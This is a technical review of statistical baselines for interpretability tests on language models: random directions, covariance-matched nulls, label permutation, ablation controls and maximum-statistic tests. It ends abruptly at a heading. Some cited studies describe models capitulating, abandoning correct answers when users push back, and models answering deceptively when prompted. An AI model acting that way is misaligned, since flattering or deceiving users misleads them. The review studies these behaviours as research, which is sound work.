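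Before the division in step 4, the expected squared length of x along uᵢ is λᵢ, so each component's weight matches its share of the variance. Luo and colleagues use a cruder version, principal-component directions that weight the top eight components equally and exclude the rest.

The participation ratio describes how evenly the variance is spread:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) equals k when k components have equal variance and the others have none. Suppose activations in a 4,096-dimensional space varied equally along 43 components and not at all along the rest. About 1 percent of an isotropic direction's squared length would lie along those 43 components, compared with all of a matched direction's.

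Matched directions also tend to be closer to each other than isotropic directions are. For two independent matched draws x and y, the average of (x · y)² is Σλᵢ², and the product of their average squared lengths is (Σλᵢ)². The ratio of these is 1/PR, so the typical size of their cosine is roughly 1/√PR, compared with 1/√d for isotropic directions. With PR = 43 and d = 4,096, these are about .15 and .016.

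### The first baseline for GPT-2

Experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations, show how a matched baseline can be built incorrectly. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel pushed an activation towards a target and measured how far it had to move before the model's predictions changed. The target was either an activation from another real text or a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations. Predictions changed after a shorter distance when the target was a real activation, which suggested that the model was especially sensitive to directions made of real features.

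The push in both cases was along target − original. After a fraction t of the way, the activation is

(1 − t) · original + t · target

At the halfway point, half of the original activation is gone, so the change in the predictions combines the effect of adding something new with the effect of removing part of the original activation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by pushing along a "mixture direction", the difference x₁ − x₂ between two other activations, which doesn't remove the original activation. If x₁ and x₂ are random draws with the same mean and covariance, their means cancel. After scaling to length 1, a random mixture direction then has the same distribution as a covariance-matched random direction from the steps above.

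In one experiment, researchers pushed activations at layer 6 on about 2 million tokens of web text, to distances of up to 101. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. For both real and random targets, directions formed by subtracting the original activation from the target changed the predictions more than mixture directions did. Random mixture directions changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did.

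The gap between real and random directions almost disappeared with mixtures. The reason is unclear, since both arms of the first experiment had subtracted the original activation. Perhaps the subtraction made up a larger share of one kind of direction than of the other. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the first report that he was less confident in the result.

The new baseline also changed how abnormal the errors of sparse autoencoders appeared. Replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the predictions far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic direction, and some researchers called the reconstruction errors pathological. At layer 6, however, the errors had nearly the same effect as mixture directions, although the match varied across layers.

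Individual autoencoder features also changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did, in every autoencoder tested. Compared with matched mixtures, feature directions had larger effects in some autoencoders and smaller effects in others, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used per token. Features had larger effects when the autoencoder used fewer of them per token. These features may be closer to what the model computes with, but Daniel Lee (2024) notes in a longer forum version that they could simply be more aligned with the top principal components.

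These comparisons use average curves and are not significance tests, and Lee and Heimersheim found the pattern less clear in individual curves. But the comparisons do show that beating isotropic directions in GPT-2 is too easy to provide much evidence about a particular feature.

### When one dimension dominates

Suppose the activations have 100 independent dimensions, one with variance 1,000 and the other 99 with variance 1. The total variance is 1,099, so the high-variance axis accounts for about 91 percent of a draw's expected squared length. Scaling every draw to length 1 lowers that axis's average share, because draws that are small on it then count as much as the others. The squared cosine between a matched direction and the high-variance axis has a median of about .82 and a mean of about .69, compared with a mean of .01 for an isotropic direction.

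The participation ratio here is only 1.2. Drawing 999 matched directions amounts largely to testing the same axis 999 times.

The effect of this on a steering test depends on how the network uses the large axis. Suppose the output score has a slope of 2 along that axis and 0.5 along a fitted direction that lies entirely in the other 99 dimensions. More than 90 percent of matched directions then have a steeper slope than the fitted one, counting only their component along the large axis. The test therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis, even if 0.5 is unusually steep for a direction in those 99 dimensions.

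If the network ignores the large axis, the error goes the other way, and the matched null, which is supposed to be stricter, becomes easier to reject. Suppose the score depends on only one of the small dimensions, with a slope of 1, and a candidate direction has a slope of 0.2. Its two-sided p-value is about .045 against isotropic directions but below .01 against matched ones, because most of a matched direction's length lies on an axis that doesn't affect the score.

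### The collapse in Qwen and Llama

In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found this kind of collapse in two widely used open models. The paper used geometric tests of whether a direction, such as one for refusing requests, lies within a three-dimensional subspace spanned by directions for moral content. Each test measures the fraction of the direction's length inside the subspace, and the null is the same fraction for covariance-matched random directions.

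The toy case shows how such a test loses power. An isotropic direction in 100 dimensions has about √(3/100), or 17 percent, of its length in any three-dimensional subspace, so 60 percent would be unusually high. But if the subspace contains the large axis, a typical matched direction has about 91 percent of its length there, so 60 percent would be low.

The table compares the two affected models with OLMo-3-7B, a third open model that did not have the problem. The last column gives the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between directions under the matched null.

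| Model | Largest dimension's share of variance | PR | PR after standardizing | Null cosine, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 | .995 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 | .90 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 | .26 |

A participation ratio near 1 means that almost all the variance lies along a single line. This is consistent with the lower figures of 59 and 32 percent if several large dimensions rise and fall together, because they would then form one principal component.

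The problem affects the moral-subspace tests on Qwen and Llama. The 95th percentile of the null projection was .92 in Qwen, so practically no direction could exceed it. In Llama it was only .36, even though the null directions there were also nearly parallel. Parallel directions all have about the same projection, which is high only if the subspace contains their shared axis. A modest null value therefore doesn't prove that the null is valid, and the cosines between null directions are a better check.

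According to Reblitz-Richardson, the problem did not affect two other groups of results. Some geometric comparisons used a permutation test or unadjusted projections, and the experiments on behaviour used no geometric null. The audit behind this claim has not been published. Because the behavioural experiments did not use the null, the paper demonstrates the collapse only for geometry, not for effects on the output. Whether the same draws would hide a real steering effect in Qwen or Llama depends on how strongly the later layers respond to the dominant axis.

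### Detecting and repairing the fault

Reblitz-Richardson recommends a positive control in addition to checking the null values and the largest dimension's share of the variance. This involves leaving out one of several directions known to belong to the subspace and measuring its projection onto the span of the others. If that projection does not exceed the null values, a low projection for another direction is not evidence that it lies outside the subspace.

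This check found a different problem in OLMo-3. At the token just before the model's answer, the held-out moral directions had projections of .40 to .47, below the null's 95th percentile of .557. No dimension dominated there, as the largest held only 0.2 percent of the variance. But the participation ratio was 14.7, so a random direction typically has about √(3/14.7), or 45 percent, of its length in a three-dimensional subspace. This makes a meaningful direction hard to distinguish from a random one.

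The test can still be useful when the participation ratio is low. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio at the corresponding token was 9.4, but the known moral directions still beat the null, .53 against .48. The positive control is therefore more informative than a cutoff on the ratio.

The main fix for a dominant dimension is to standardize, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before fitting directions and drawing the null directions. This raised the participation ratio in Qwen from 1.0 to 39. However, standardizing discards the differences in variance that the matched null is meant to preserve. In the toy case, where the dimensions are uncorrelated, it turns the matched directions into isotropic ones.

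An alternative to standardizing is to delete every dimension that holds more than 5 percent of the variance. The two methods gave opposite results on one test of the refusal direction. The direction's projection was .20 after standardizing, above the controls at .10, but .21 after deletion, below the controls at .45 to .55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the null can settle such a case, and suggests measuring at another token or with another prompt format.

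In another experiment from the same work, the matched null prevented a false positive. As increasingly strong reasons for complying with a harmful request were inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the activations moved steadily along the refusal direction towards compliance. But about one in five matched random directions showed as much movement, with p-values between .17 and .23. The movement was therefore not specific to refusal, and did not confirm that the model's decision was changing along that direction.

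All these cases come from one research programme, and the collapse appeared in two of its models. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the paper can only describe faults that someone noticed. Still, anyone can check for the collapse by looking at the covariance, which they have to compute anyway to draw matched directions.

### Matched directions against shuffled labels

Label permutation was a stricter test than matched directions in *What Would Falsify It?*. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The study then asked the models why they had chosen it, and tested whether the explanation depends on the model's representation of which option the expert named.

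To find that representation, the researchers ran each question twice, with the expert naming option X or another wrong option X′, and subtracted the activations:

h(X′) − h(X) ≈ β(X′) − β(X)

Subtracting removes whatever is specific to the question. A least-squares fit over many questions gives one vector β for each option. The direction for a new question is β(X′) − β(X), scaled to length 1. The questions were split into five groups, and the fit for each question used only the four groups that did not contain it.

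To get the label-permuted directions, they shuffled the options separately in each training question. They removed each direction, fitted or null, at the token where the model gives its answer, then measured how far the first word of the explanation shifted towards what it would have been with the other cue. A score of 1 means the shift was as large as the one caused by changing the cue.

The table shows the average scores in two of the models. The null rows give the range over three random seeds.

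| Direction removed | Llama-3.2-3B (335 questions) | Qwen3-1.7B (194 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | .0028 | .0000 |
| Label-permuted | .0017 to .0022 | −.0026 to −.0010 |
| Covariance-matched | −.0010 to −.0003 | .0030 to .0055 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction had a larger effect than the matched random directions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for all three seeds. But the label-permuted directions reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the fitted direction's effect. A researcher who ran only the matched null would have concluded that the explanation depends specifically on the fitted direction.

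The fitted direction failed the test because of the study's decision rule, which required the null's effect to be less than half of the fitted direction's, with 95 percent confidence. The fitted direction still had a larger effect than the label-permuted directions, and the interval for the difference excluded zero with two of the three seeds. This suggests a small specific effect on top of a larger nonspecific one, which together are only about 0.3 percent of the effect of changing the cue.

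One possible reason the matched directions were so easy to beat is that the study drew them separately for each question. Some would shift the explanation towards the other cue and some away from it, and these shifts can cancel in the average. If they do, the comparison is close to a test against zero.

Label-permuted directions, by contrast, probably retain much of the information about the cue. With at most seven options, the differences between the β vectors span at most six dimensions, and in Llama-3.2-3B these differences accounted for about 95 percent of the squared length of the held-out activation differences. A label-permuted direction is a weighted sum of such differences, so most of it should lie in those six dimensions too. Two random directions in a six-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about .41. This estimate of the overlap is inferred from how the directions are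 constructed, but it is similar to the alignment that Luo and colleagues measured for sign-randomized directions. If it is right, removing a label-permuted direction also removes information about the cue, so the failed comparison doesn't show that the explanation is independent of the cue.

The evidence that shuffled labels are the stricter null comes mainly from this one model. In Qwen3-1.7B, the fitted direction had no measurable effect for either null to reproduce, and the matched directions had a larger average effect than the shuffled-label directions. In Qwen3-8B, removing the fitted direction also had no effect distinguishable from zero.

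### Unequal edits

*What Would Falsify It?* also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, which can differ even between directions of equal length. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a label-permuted direction took out 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as removing the fitted one, so that comparison is fair in this respect. Removing a matched direction took out about 1.9 times as much. The fitted direction still had a larger effect, but we can't tell from the matched null's score what an edit of equal size would do.

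The imbalance matters more for the only result that passed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers replaced the activation's component along each direction with its value under the other cue. The fitted direction scored .00047 and beat both nulls with all three seeds. But its edits were roughly three times as large as those for label-permuted directions and twelve times as large as those for matched ones. This is partly because the replacement shifts the activation by the difference between the two cues along the tested direction, and the fitted direction was built to point along that difference.

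Label-permuted directions produced edits 36 to 39 percent as large as the fitted direction's and had 16 to 23 percent of its effect. If the effect grew in proportion to the size of the edit, the difference in size would explain only part of the fitted direction's advantage. The study did not test whether the effect is proportional, and it treats the pass as inconclusive. Matching the sizes of the edits before comparing effects would remove the problem.

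### What each null holds fixed

| Null direction | What it preserves | Risk of a false positive | Risk of lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Length only | High for claims about a concept, since many directions in the high-variance part of the space can pass | Low |
| Covariance-matched | Variances and correlations of the activations | Rises if the network ignores a dominant dimension, or if random effects cancel in an average | Severe if a dominant dimension strongly affects the measurement |
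| Covariance-matched after standardizing | Correlations, but not the differences in variance | Closer to that of isotropic directions | Lower, unless the activations still occupy few dimensions |
| Label-permuted | The examples and the fitting procedure | Remains if the labels also track something other than the concept | High if shuffled fits stay close to the real direction |

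## Removing a direction and comparing with random removals

Steering shows what a network does when researchers add a direction, but not whether the network was already using that direction. To test that, researchers remove the direction, measure how much performance drops, and compare the drop with those from removing random directions. Removing a fitted direction often lowers performance much more than removing a random one. But both large and small drops are easy to misread, because the information the removed direction represents usually remains elsewhere in the activations.

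### The random-removal test

The direction usually comes from a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict some quantity from a layer's activations. Researchers remove this direction and many random ones, one at a time, from the same layer. The simulation p-value depends on how many of the random removals reduce accuracy at least as much as removing the probe's direction does.

A random isotropic direction holds on average only 1/d of the variance of the activations, where d is their dimension, so removing one usually changes very little. The drops from random removals cluster near zero, and removing almost any direction with a measurable effect will produce a larger drop. Comparing a single direction with random ones is therefore close to testing the zero null.

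A random removal can also fail as a control because it has no effect on the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checks for this. The researchers removed a direction for a behaviour they call derailing from all 80 layers of a language model, in two runs of 50 answers each. The number of derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 in one run and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the answers, so it did disturb the model, but it left 19 and 23 derailed answers. However, each run used only one random direction, so its simulation p-value could not fall below 1/2.

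### Where the control came from

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the random-removal control. The study tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, uses grammatical properties such as parts of speech to make its predictions.

They removed each property by iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the classifier's directions, and repeats on what remains until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If this harmed word prediction less than removing the property's directions did, they concluded that the property's directions were important for predicting words. Otherwise, they concluded there was no evidence that the model used them.

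BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 percent.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy, fitted removal | Accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
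| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier predicted from BERT's activations whether a word started a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers.

They also report no significant correlation between a property's readability and its importance (p = .871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a rank correlation must reach about .89 to be significant. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because it is a clear case of readable information that the rest of the network did not need.

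Another control tested whether the removal had taken out other information along with the property. The researchers gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97 percent for coarse parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

### When the random control removes too much

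Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. They needed more rounds of projection, and for two properties the random removal now reduced accuracy more than the fitted one. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 8.7 percent after the fitted removal and 4.7 percent after the random one. For fine-grained parts of speech, it was 14.6 and 4.9 percent.

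The number of dimensions probably explains much of this. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the new runs removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine-grained parts of speech. Random directions are almost always linearly independent, so removing 779 of them deletes everything and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. Fitted directions overlap much more. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, removing 738 fitted directions reduced the number of independent dimensions in the activations by only 425.

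Removing the same number of directions can therefore remove different amounts from the representation. Here the random control was too destructive, so a property that BERT used could fail the test.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried two methods that remove one direction per class. Mean projection uses the difference between the mean of a class and the mean of the rest. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes all linearly readable information about the property. These methods removed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 percent, while mean projection lowered it to 79, 65 and 87 percent and LEACE to 87, 71 and 90 percent. These are single runs, but the gaps are much larger than the damage from the random removals.

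### Five hundred random removals

Many researchers remove only the classifier's direction. Jiang examined this practice in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), combining a sequence of reorderings of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The networks had four layers of 128 dimensions. They included transformers, the design behind most language models, and Mamba and older recurrent networks, which update a running memory. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained models with 130 to 410 million parameters.

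The main significance tests compared a fitted direction with 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about .002. Jiang applied Holm's correction across eight tests (two tasks, two networks and two kinds of control), and every corrected p-value was .02 or lower.

The other kind of control used 200 random directions chosen to hold about as much variance as the fitted one, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201. If four of the eight tests used each control and no random direction had as large an effect as the fitted one, the largest corrected p-value would be 4/201, or .0199. So the reported limit of .02 seems to reflect the number of random draws rather than the strength of the effects.

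The variance matching may not have worked well. Jiang chose the 200 controls from 10,000 random candidates, aiming for a variance within 20 percent of the fitted direction's. But most fitted directions had tens of times as much variance as a random one. Even if all the variance lay along a single dimension, fewer than one in 10,000 isotropic random directions would have at least 16 times the average variance. The procedure widens the 20 percent band when there are too few matches, which means many of the controls probably removed much less variance than the fitted direction did.

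Jiang calls these comparisons permutation tests, but they involve no shuffled labels, so they test the random-direction null rather than the shuffled-label null. The p-values therefore do not show that the drop depends on the labels being right. Jiang trained classifiers on shuffled labels elsewhere in the paper, but only to check that the classifiers could not read meaningless labels.

### Refitting the classifier

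After removing each direction, Jiang trained a new classifier on the activations that remained. If the removal had erased the information, the new classifier should have done worse. In a transformer counting brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. In a Mamba network tracking parity, it went from .987 to .988. Across 15 combinations of task and network, each trained four times, accuracy changed by no more than .02 in 58 of 60 cases.

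Jiang explains this with a network that stores the same answer twice. Let y be 0 or 1, and let the activations be

h = (y, y)

Suppose the classifier reads only the first number, so v = (1, 0). Removing v gives h′ = (0, y). The old classifier no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second number. The network's own performance collapses if its later layers use the first copy, but its output doesn't change if they use the second.

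The network may therefore rely heavily on y even if the drop is small, because it may be using a copy that the removal left in place. A significant drop shows that the network was sensitive to the removed direction, but not that this direction carried all the information. In Jiang's bracket task, removing one direction reduced a network's accuracy by close to a third, yet a new classifier could still recover the nesting depth perfectly.

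The sizes of these drops are uncertain. For parity, the appendix on the significance tests lists average drops of 19 and 32 percent, which are hard to reconcile with the main text, where removing any single direction causes a drop of 4.9 percent or less. The refitting result does not depend on these sizes.

A small drop can also come from how researchers scale the activations. They often train the classifier on standardized activations, then convert the direction back to the original scale. Suppose two dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the classifier weights them equally. The converted weights are 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the dimension that hardly varies, and removing it removes very little of the variation in the activations.

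In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the fitted direction accounted for about as much variance as a random one, and removing it eliminated 0.02 percent of the model's accuracy above chance. Removing around 255 fitted directions from the same model eliminated 89 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for random ones.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

As an alternative to the single removal, Jiang uses the iterative projection from amnesic probing and compares it with removing random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows the average percentage of above-chance accuracy that the small networks lose, where 100 percent means the network is guessing.

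| Task | Network | Dimensions removed | Loss, fitted removal | Loss, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

A network can lose 96 random dimensions out of 128 and still track parity. The remaining 32 dimensions keep, on average, a quarter of any vector's squared length, or about half its length. If parity lies along one line, a shorter copy of it remains after every random removal, whereas the fitted removal targets that line directly. Random removals disrupt bracket counting more easily, and the comparison for that task is much clearer at 32 dimensions than at 100.

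In one of the four Mamba networks trained on parity, removing 23 directions left a new linear classifier at .514 accuracy, where guessing gives .5, and the network lost no accuracy. Because the new classifier did little better than guessing, we can conclude from the network's unchanged accuracy that it did not need linearly readable parity at that layer. It could still have used parity stored in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

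Removing information completely is difficult in larger models. Only 4 of 16 runs on the pretrained models reached chance within Jiang's limit of 256 directions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model. The information stayed fully readable after a direction for truth was removed, and the paper calls its removal result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

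A researcher who tests only the layer with the most readable information could also miss a larger effect in another layer. In the pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on brackets, the classifier did best in the last layer, at 99 percent, but removing its direction there reduced the accuracy above chance by only 0.7 percent. The same kind of removal four layers earlier reduced it by 46 percent.

### Information that the model does not use

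Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a classifier for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the classifier's direction into sparse-autoencoder features to separate those that carry information about truth from those that affect the model's answer. They ranked the features by alignment with the classifier, and again by how steeply the model's answer changed with each feature. Only about 12 percent of the top features were the same in both rankings.

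Removing 16 features from near the top of both rankings reversed 13 percent of the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the classifier reversed 6 percent, even though it shifted the classifier's reading about five times as much. Removing 16 random features reversed 1 percent.

The random control is weak here because most of the autoencoder's 16,384 features have a coefficient of zero for any one input, so removing randomly chosen ones usually does nothing. This fits the finding that random removals left the model's predictions almost unchanged. A fairer test would have drawn the controls from features active on the same prompts.

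The comparison between the two fitted groups is more useful, although the gradient ranking was designed to favour features that affect the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12 percent of answers reversed for one group and 8.5 percent for the other.

### A direction for giving in to the user

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that represents capitulation, where a language model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions, pushed back on the answers in four ways, including simple doubt and an emotional appeal, and graded the models' second answers. A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a hold is a correct answer that stays correct.

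They recorded the activations just before the second answer. For each question with both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation before a hold from the average before a flip, then averaged these differences over questions to get the direction. The probe score, calculated on questions left out of the fit, is the probability that a randomly chosen flip lies further along this direction than a randomly chosen hold, so guessing gives .5.

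A direction qualified for removal if its score was at least .70 and exceeded a permutation threshold. This threshold was two standard deviations above the average score from 20 shuffles of the flip and hold labels within each question. Three directions were removed, including one that scored below .70 and served as a negative control.

| Model | Probe score | Permutation threshold | Flip rate before removal | Change in points (95% interval) |
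|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .632 | .580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .710 | .602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .778 | .574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no detectable effect, even though the direction's score of .632 was clearly above its permutation null. If the shuffled scores averaged about .5, their standard deviation was about .04, which puts .632 more than three standard deviations above the average.

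These results do not conflict, because the two tests have different null hypotheses. Rejecting the permutation test's null, as in RCAV, means that the labels are related to the activations, so the activations contain information about whether the model will flip. But unlike RCAV's score, the probe score does not measure any change in the output, so it cannot show whether the model uses that information.

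The information may be about the wording of the pushback rather than the model's decision. Each question had one exchange per type of pushback, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involved different types. Qwen2.5-1.5B flipped on 37 questions under simple doubt but not under the emotional appeal, and on only 15 the other way round. A direction from holds to flips therefore points partly from emotional wording towards simple doubt. As with stripes and contrast, the wording alone could lead to a rejection of the null hypothesis.

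Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, 57 percent of heads exceeded their own permutation thresholds, compared with 25 percent in the middle layers. But directions fitted separately for each type of pushback all had positive cosine similarity with each other, so wording is probably not the whole explanation.

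### What three removals can support

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether removing a direction will change behaviour, while statistical significance does not. Their claim about probe quality goes well beyond the evidence. Their claim about significance is reasonable as a warning, since all three directions beat their permutation nulls but only one removal had a clear effect.

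The test in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not detect an effect, but this does not prove that there was none. Its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, the size of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The published intervals imply a p-value of about .32 for the difference between the two models' effects. The effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ (p about .01), but these models also come from different families and had different training.

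The three effects don't rise steadily with the probe score either, since the estimated reduction was larger at .632 than at .710. Only the best-scoring direction had a detectable effect, which would happen one time in three if that effect were equally likely to turn up in any of the three models. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored .720 and qualified for removal, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that test because of its cost. They predict it will show no effect.

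Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the study compares the model after the removal with the same model without it. This tests the zero null, and the study reports no removals of random directions. The negative control shows that one removal had little visible effect in a different, smaller model, but this doesn't rule out that removing an arbitrary direction from every layer of Qwen2.5-7B would also reduce flips. Repeating the removal in Qwen2.5-7B with several hundred random directions would test this directly.

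### Measurement choices that can create or hide an effect

Aamir and Bin Adil found that how the models were run could matter as much as the removal. With the same model and prompts, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed more than 10 percent of the labels. If the runs with and without removal used different precision, that alone could produce a difference of several points, so they ran everything in 32-bit arithmetic.

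The software for removing directions caused a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B, producing repetitive loops in 13 percent of answers, compared with under 1 percent with the ordinary software. Both sides of each comparison used the removal software and had loops equally often, so the loops should not create a false positive. But they make it less certain that the missing effect in this model reflects how it normally behaves.

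Researchers can also get the result they expect through their choice of how to grade answers. When Aamir and Bin Adil counted only flips to a wrong answer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, simple doubt was more effective than the emotional appeal (p = .003). When they also counted answers that the model withdrew without replacing, the emotional appeal was more effective, though not significantly (p = .079). Choosing between these definitions of a flip after seeing both results would raise the false positive rate. Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model as the grader, and it agreed with a human on 81 percent of a sample from the two small models in their earlier study.

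That study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), shows how easily a direction can look real when researchers score it on the data used to fit it. With 52 exchanges from 13 questions, a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored .81 on its training data but .53 on questions left out of the fit, no better than with shuffled labels.

The permutation threshold can be unreliable too. With 20 shuffles, a simulation p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or .048, so the study set each attention head's threshold at the mean of its shuffled scores plus two standard deviations. This works best when the shuffled scores are roughly normal, and for many heads they were not. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head scored .840, above the .821 that marked the 95th percentile of the highest score across all 784 heads in each shuffle. But it was below its own threshold of .924, because a few extreme shuffles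 had inflated the standard deviation.

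## Choosing the best of many features before testing it

The best of many scores tends to be high even when every score is noise. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore compared their best attention head's score with the highest score among all 784 heads in each shuffle. The problem is larger with sparse autoencoders, which give a researcher tens of thousands of directions to search. Someone who scans them all and tests the best one on the same data will almost always get a significant result. The researcher can correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data, or by testing the chosen direction on data not used to choose it.

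### What a search finds in noise

Suppose a researcher tests 16,000 features at α = .05 and none of them is related to the concept. On average, 16,000 × .05 = 800 of the tests reject the null hypothesis. If the tests are independent, the smallest p-value is typically about .00004. The feature with that p-value scores about 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence if it were the only feature tested.

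Searching over layers and steering strengths also makes false positives more likely. Trying one meaningless direction at eight layers and five strengths means running 40 tests. If these were independent and each had a 5 percent false positive rate, there would be an 87 percent chance of at least one false positive. Neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. RCAV's correction covers the layers tested, but a correction for a search has to cover every combination the researcher tried, including those left out of the published paper.

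Bonferroni's correction would work here, but with simulated p-values it would need at least 319,999 shuffles for 16,000 features.

### Comparing the winner with other winners

The maximum-statistic permutation test compares the best real score with the best scores from shuffled data.

1. Score every feature using the real labels, and record the highest score, M.
2. Shuffle the labels once, score every feature again using the same shuffled labels, and record the new highest score.
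3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled maxima.
4. Calculate the simulation p-value as usual, by counting the shuffled maxima that are at least as large as M.

The p-value accounts for the whole search because each shuffled data set goes through the same search as the real one. Like any label permutation test, this one requires the labels to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

The researcher can also test individual features by taking the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima as a threshold and accepting every feature whose score exceeds it. Suppose 20 of the 16,000 features are related to the labels. A false positive requires one of the other 15,980 to exceed the threshold. The best of those 15,980 scores cannot be higher than the best of all 16,000, so the probability of any false positive stays at about 5 percent or less. This assumes that shuffling reproduces how the irrelevant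 features' scores vary together, even though it destroys the real effects in the other 20.

Statisticians call the control of false positives weak if it holds only when every null hypothesis is true, and strong if it holds whichever ones are true. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) reports that the maximum-statistic test provides both. The paper also shows that the test is equivalent to the Dunn-Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. For 16,000 independent features and a 5% overall chance of a false positive, the threshold for each feature is .0000032 instead of .0000031.

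The advantage over Bonferroni grows when features are correlated, because each shuffle applies to all the features at once and so preserves their correlations. If all 16,000 features were copies of one another, the threshold for each would be the ordinary .05. The test also needs far fewer shuffles because it makes only one comparison. Nineteen shuffles are enough to reach p = .05, however many features there are.

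### A search for philosophical features

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used this test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They gave it twenty introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and twenty practical ones, such as requests for recipes, and collected 100 answers to each prompt. Eight recurring words, including "consciousness" and "reality", appeared in 1,633 of the 2,000 introspective answers and almost none of the practical ones.

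The researchers then averaged the activation of each of about 32,000 autoencoder features over each answer. For each feature, they calculated the difference between its average for the 1,633 philosophical answers and its average for 1,994 practical ones, and they used the largest difference as their test statistic. They randomly reassigned the answers to the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time.

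The shuffled maxima averaged 1.43, and 95 percent of them lay between 0.60 and 3.34. The real maximum was 31.55, and none of the 200 shuffles reached it. The p-value is therefore 1/201 (just under 0.005), the smallest possible with 200 shuffles.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen mainly studied a different feature from the one with this maximum. They ranked features by a score that also compared the philosophical answers with the remaining introspective ones. The top feature in that ranking, which they call F-phil and label "philosophy of mind", had a difference of 11.87, while the feature with 31.55 came fifteenth. The test is still valid, because it compares one maximum with other maxima. F-phil also passes, because 11.87 is well above the threshold from the shuffled maxima.

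### Why the test used raw differences

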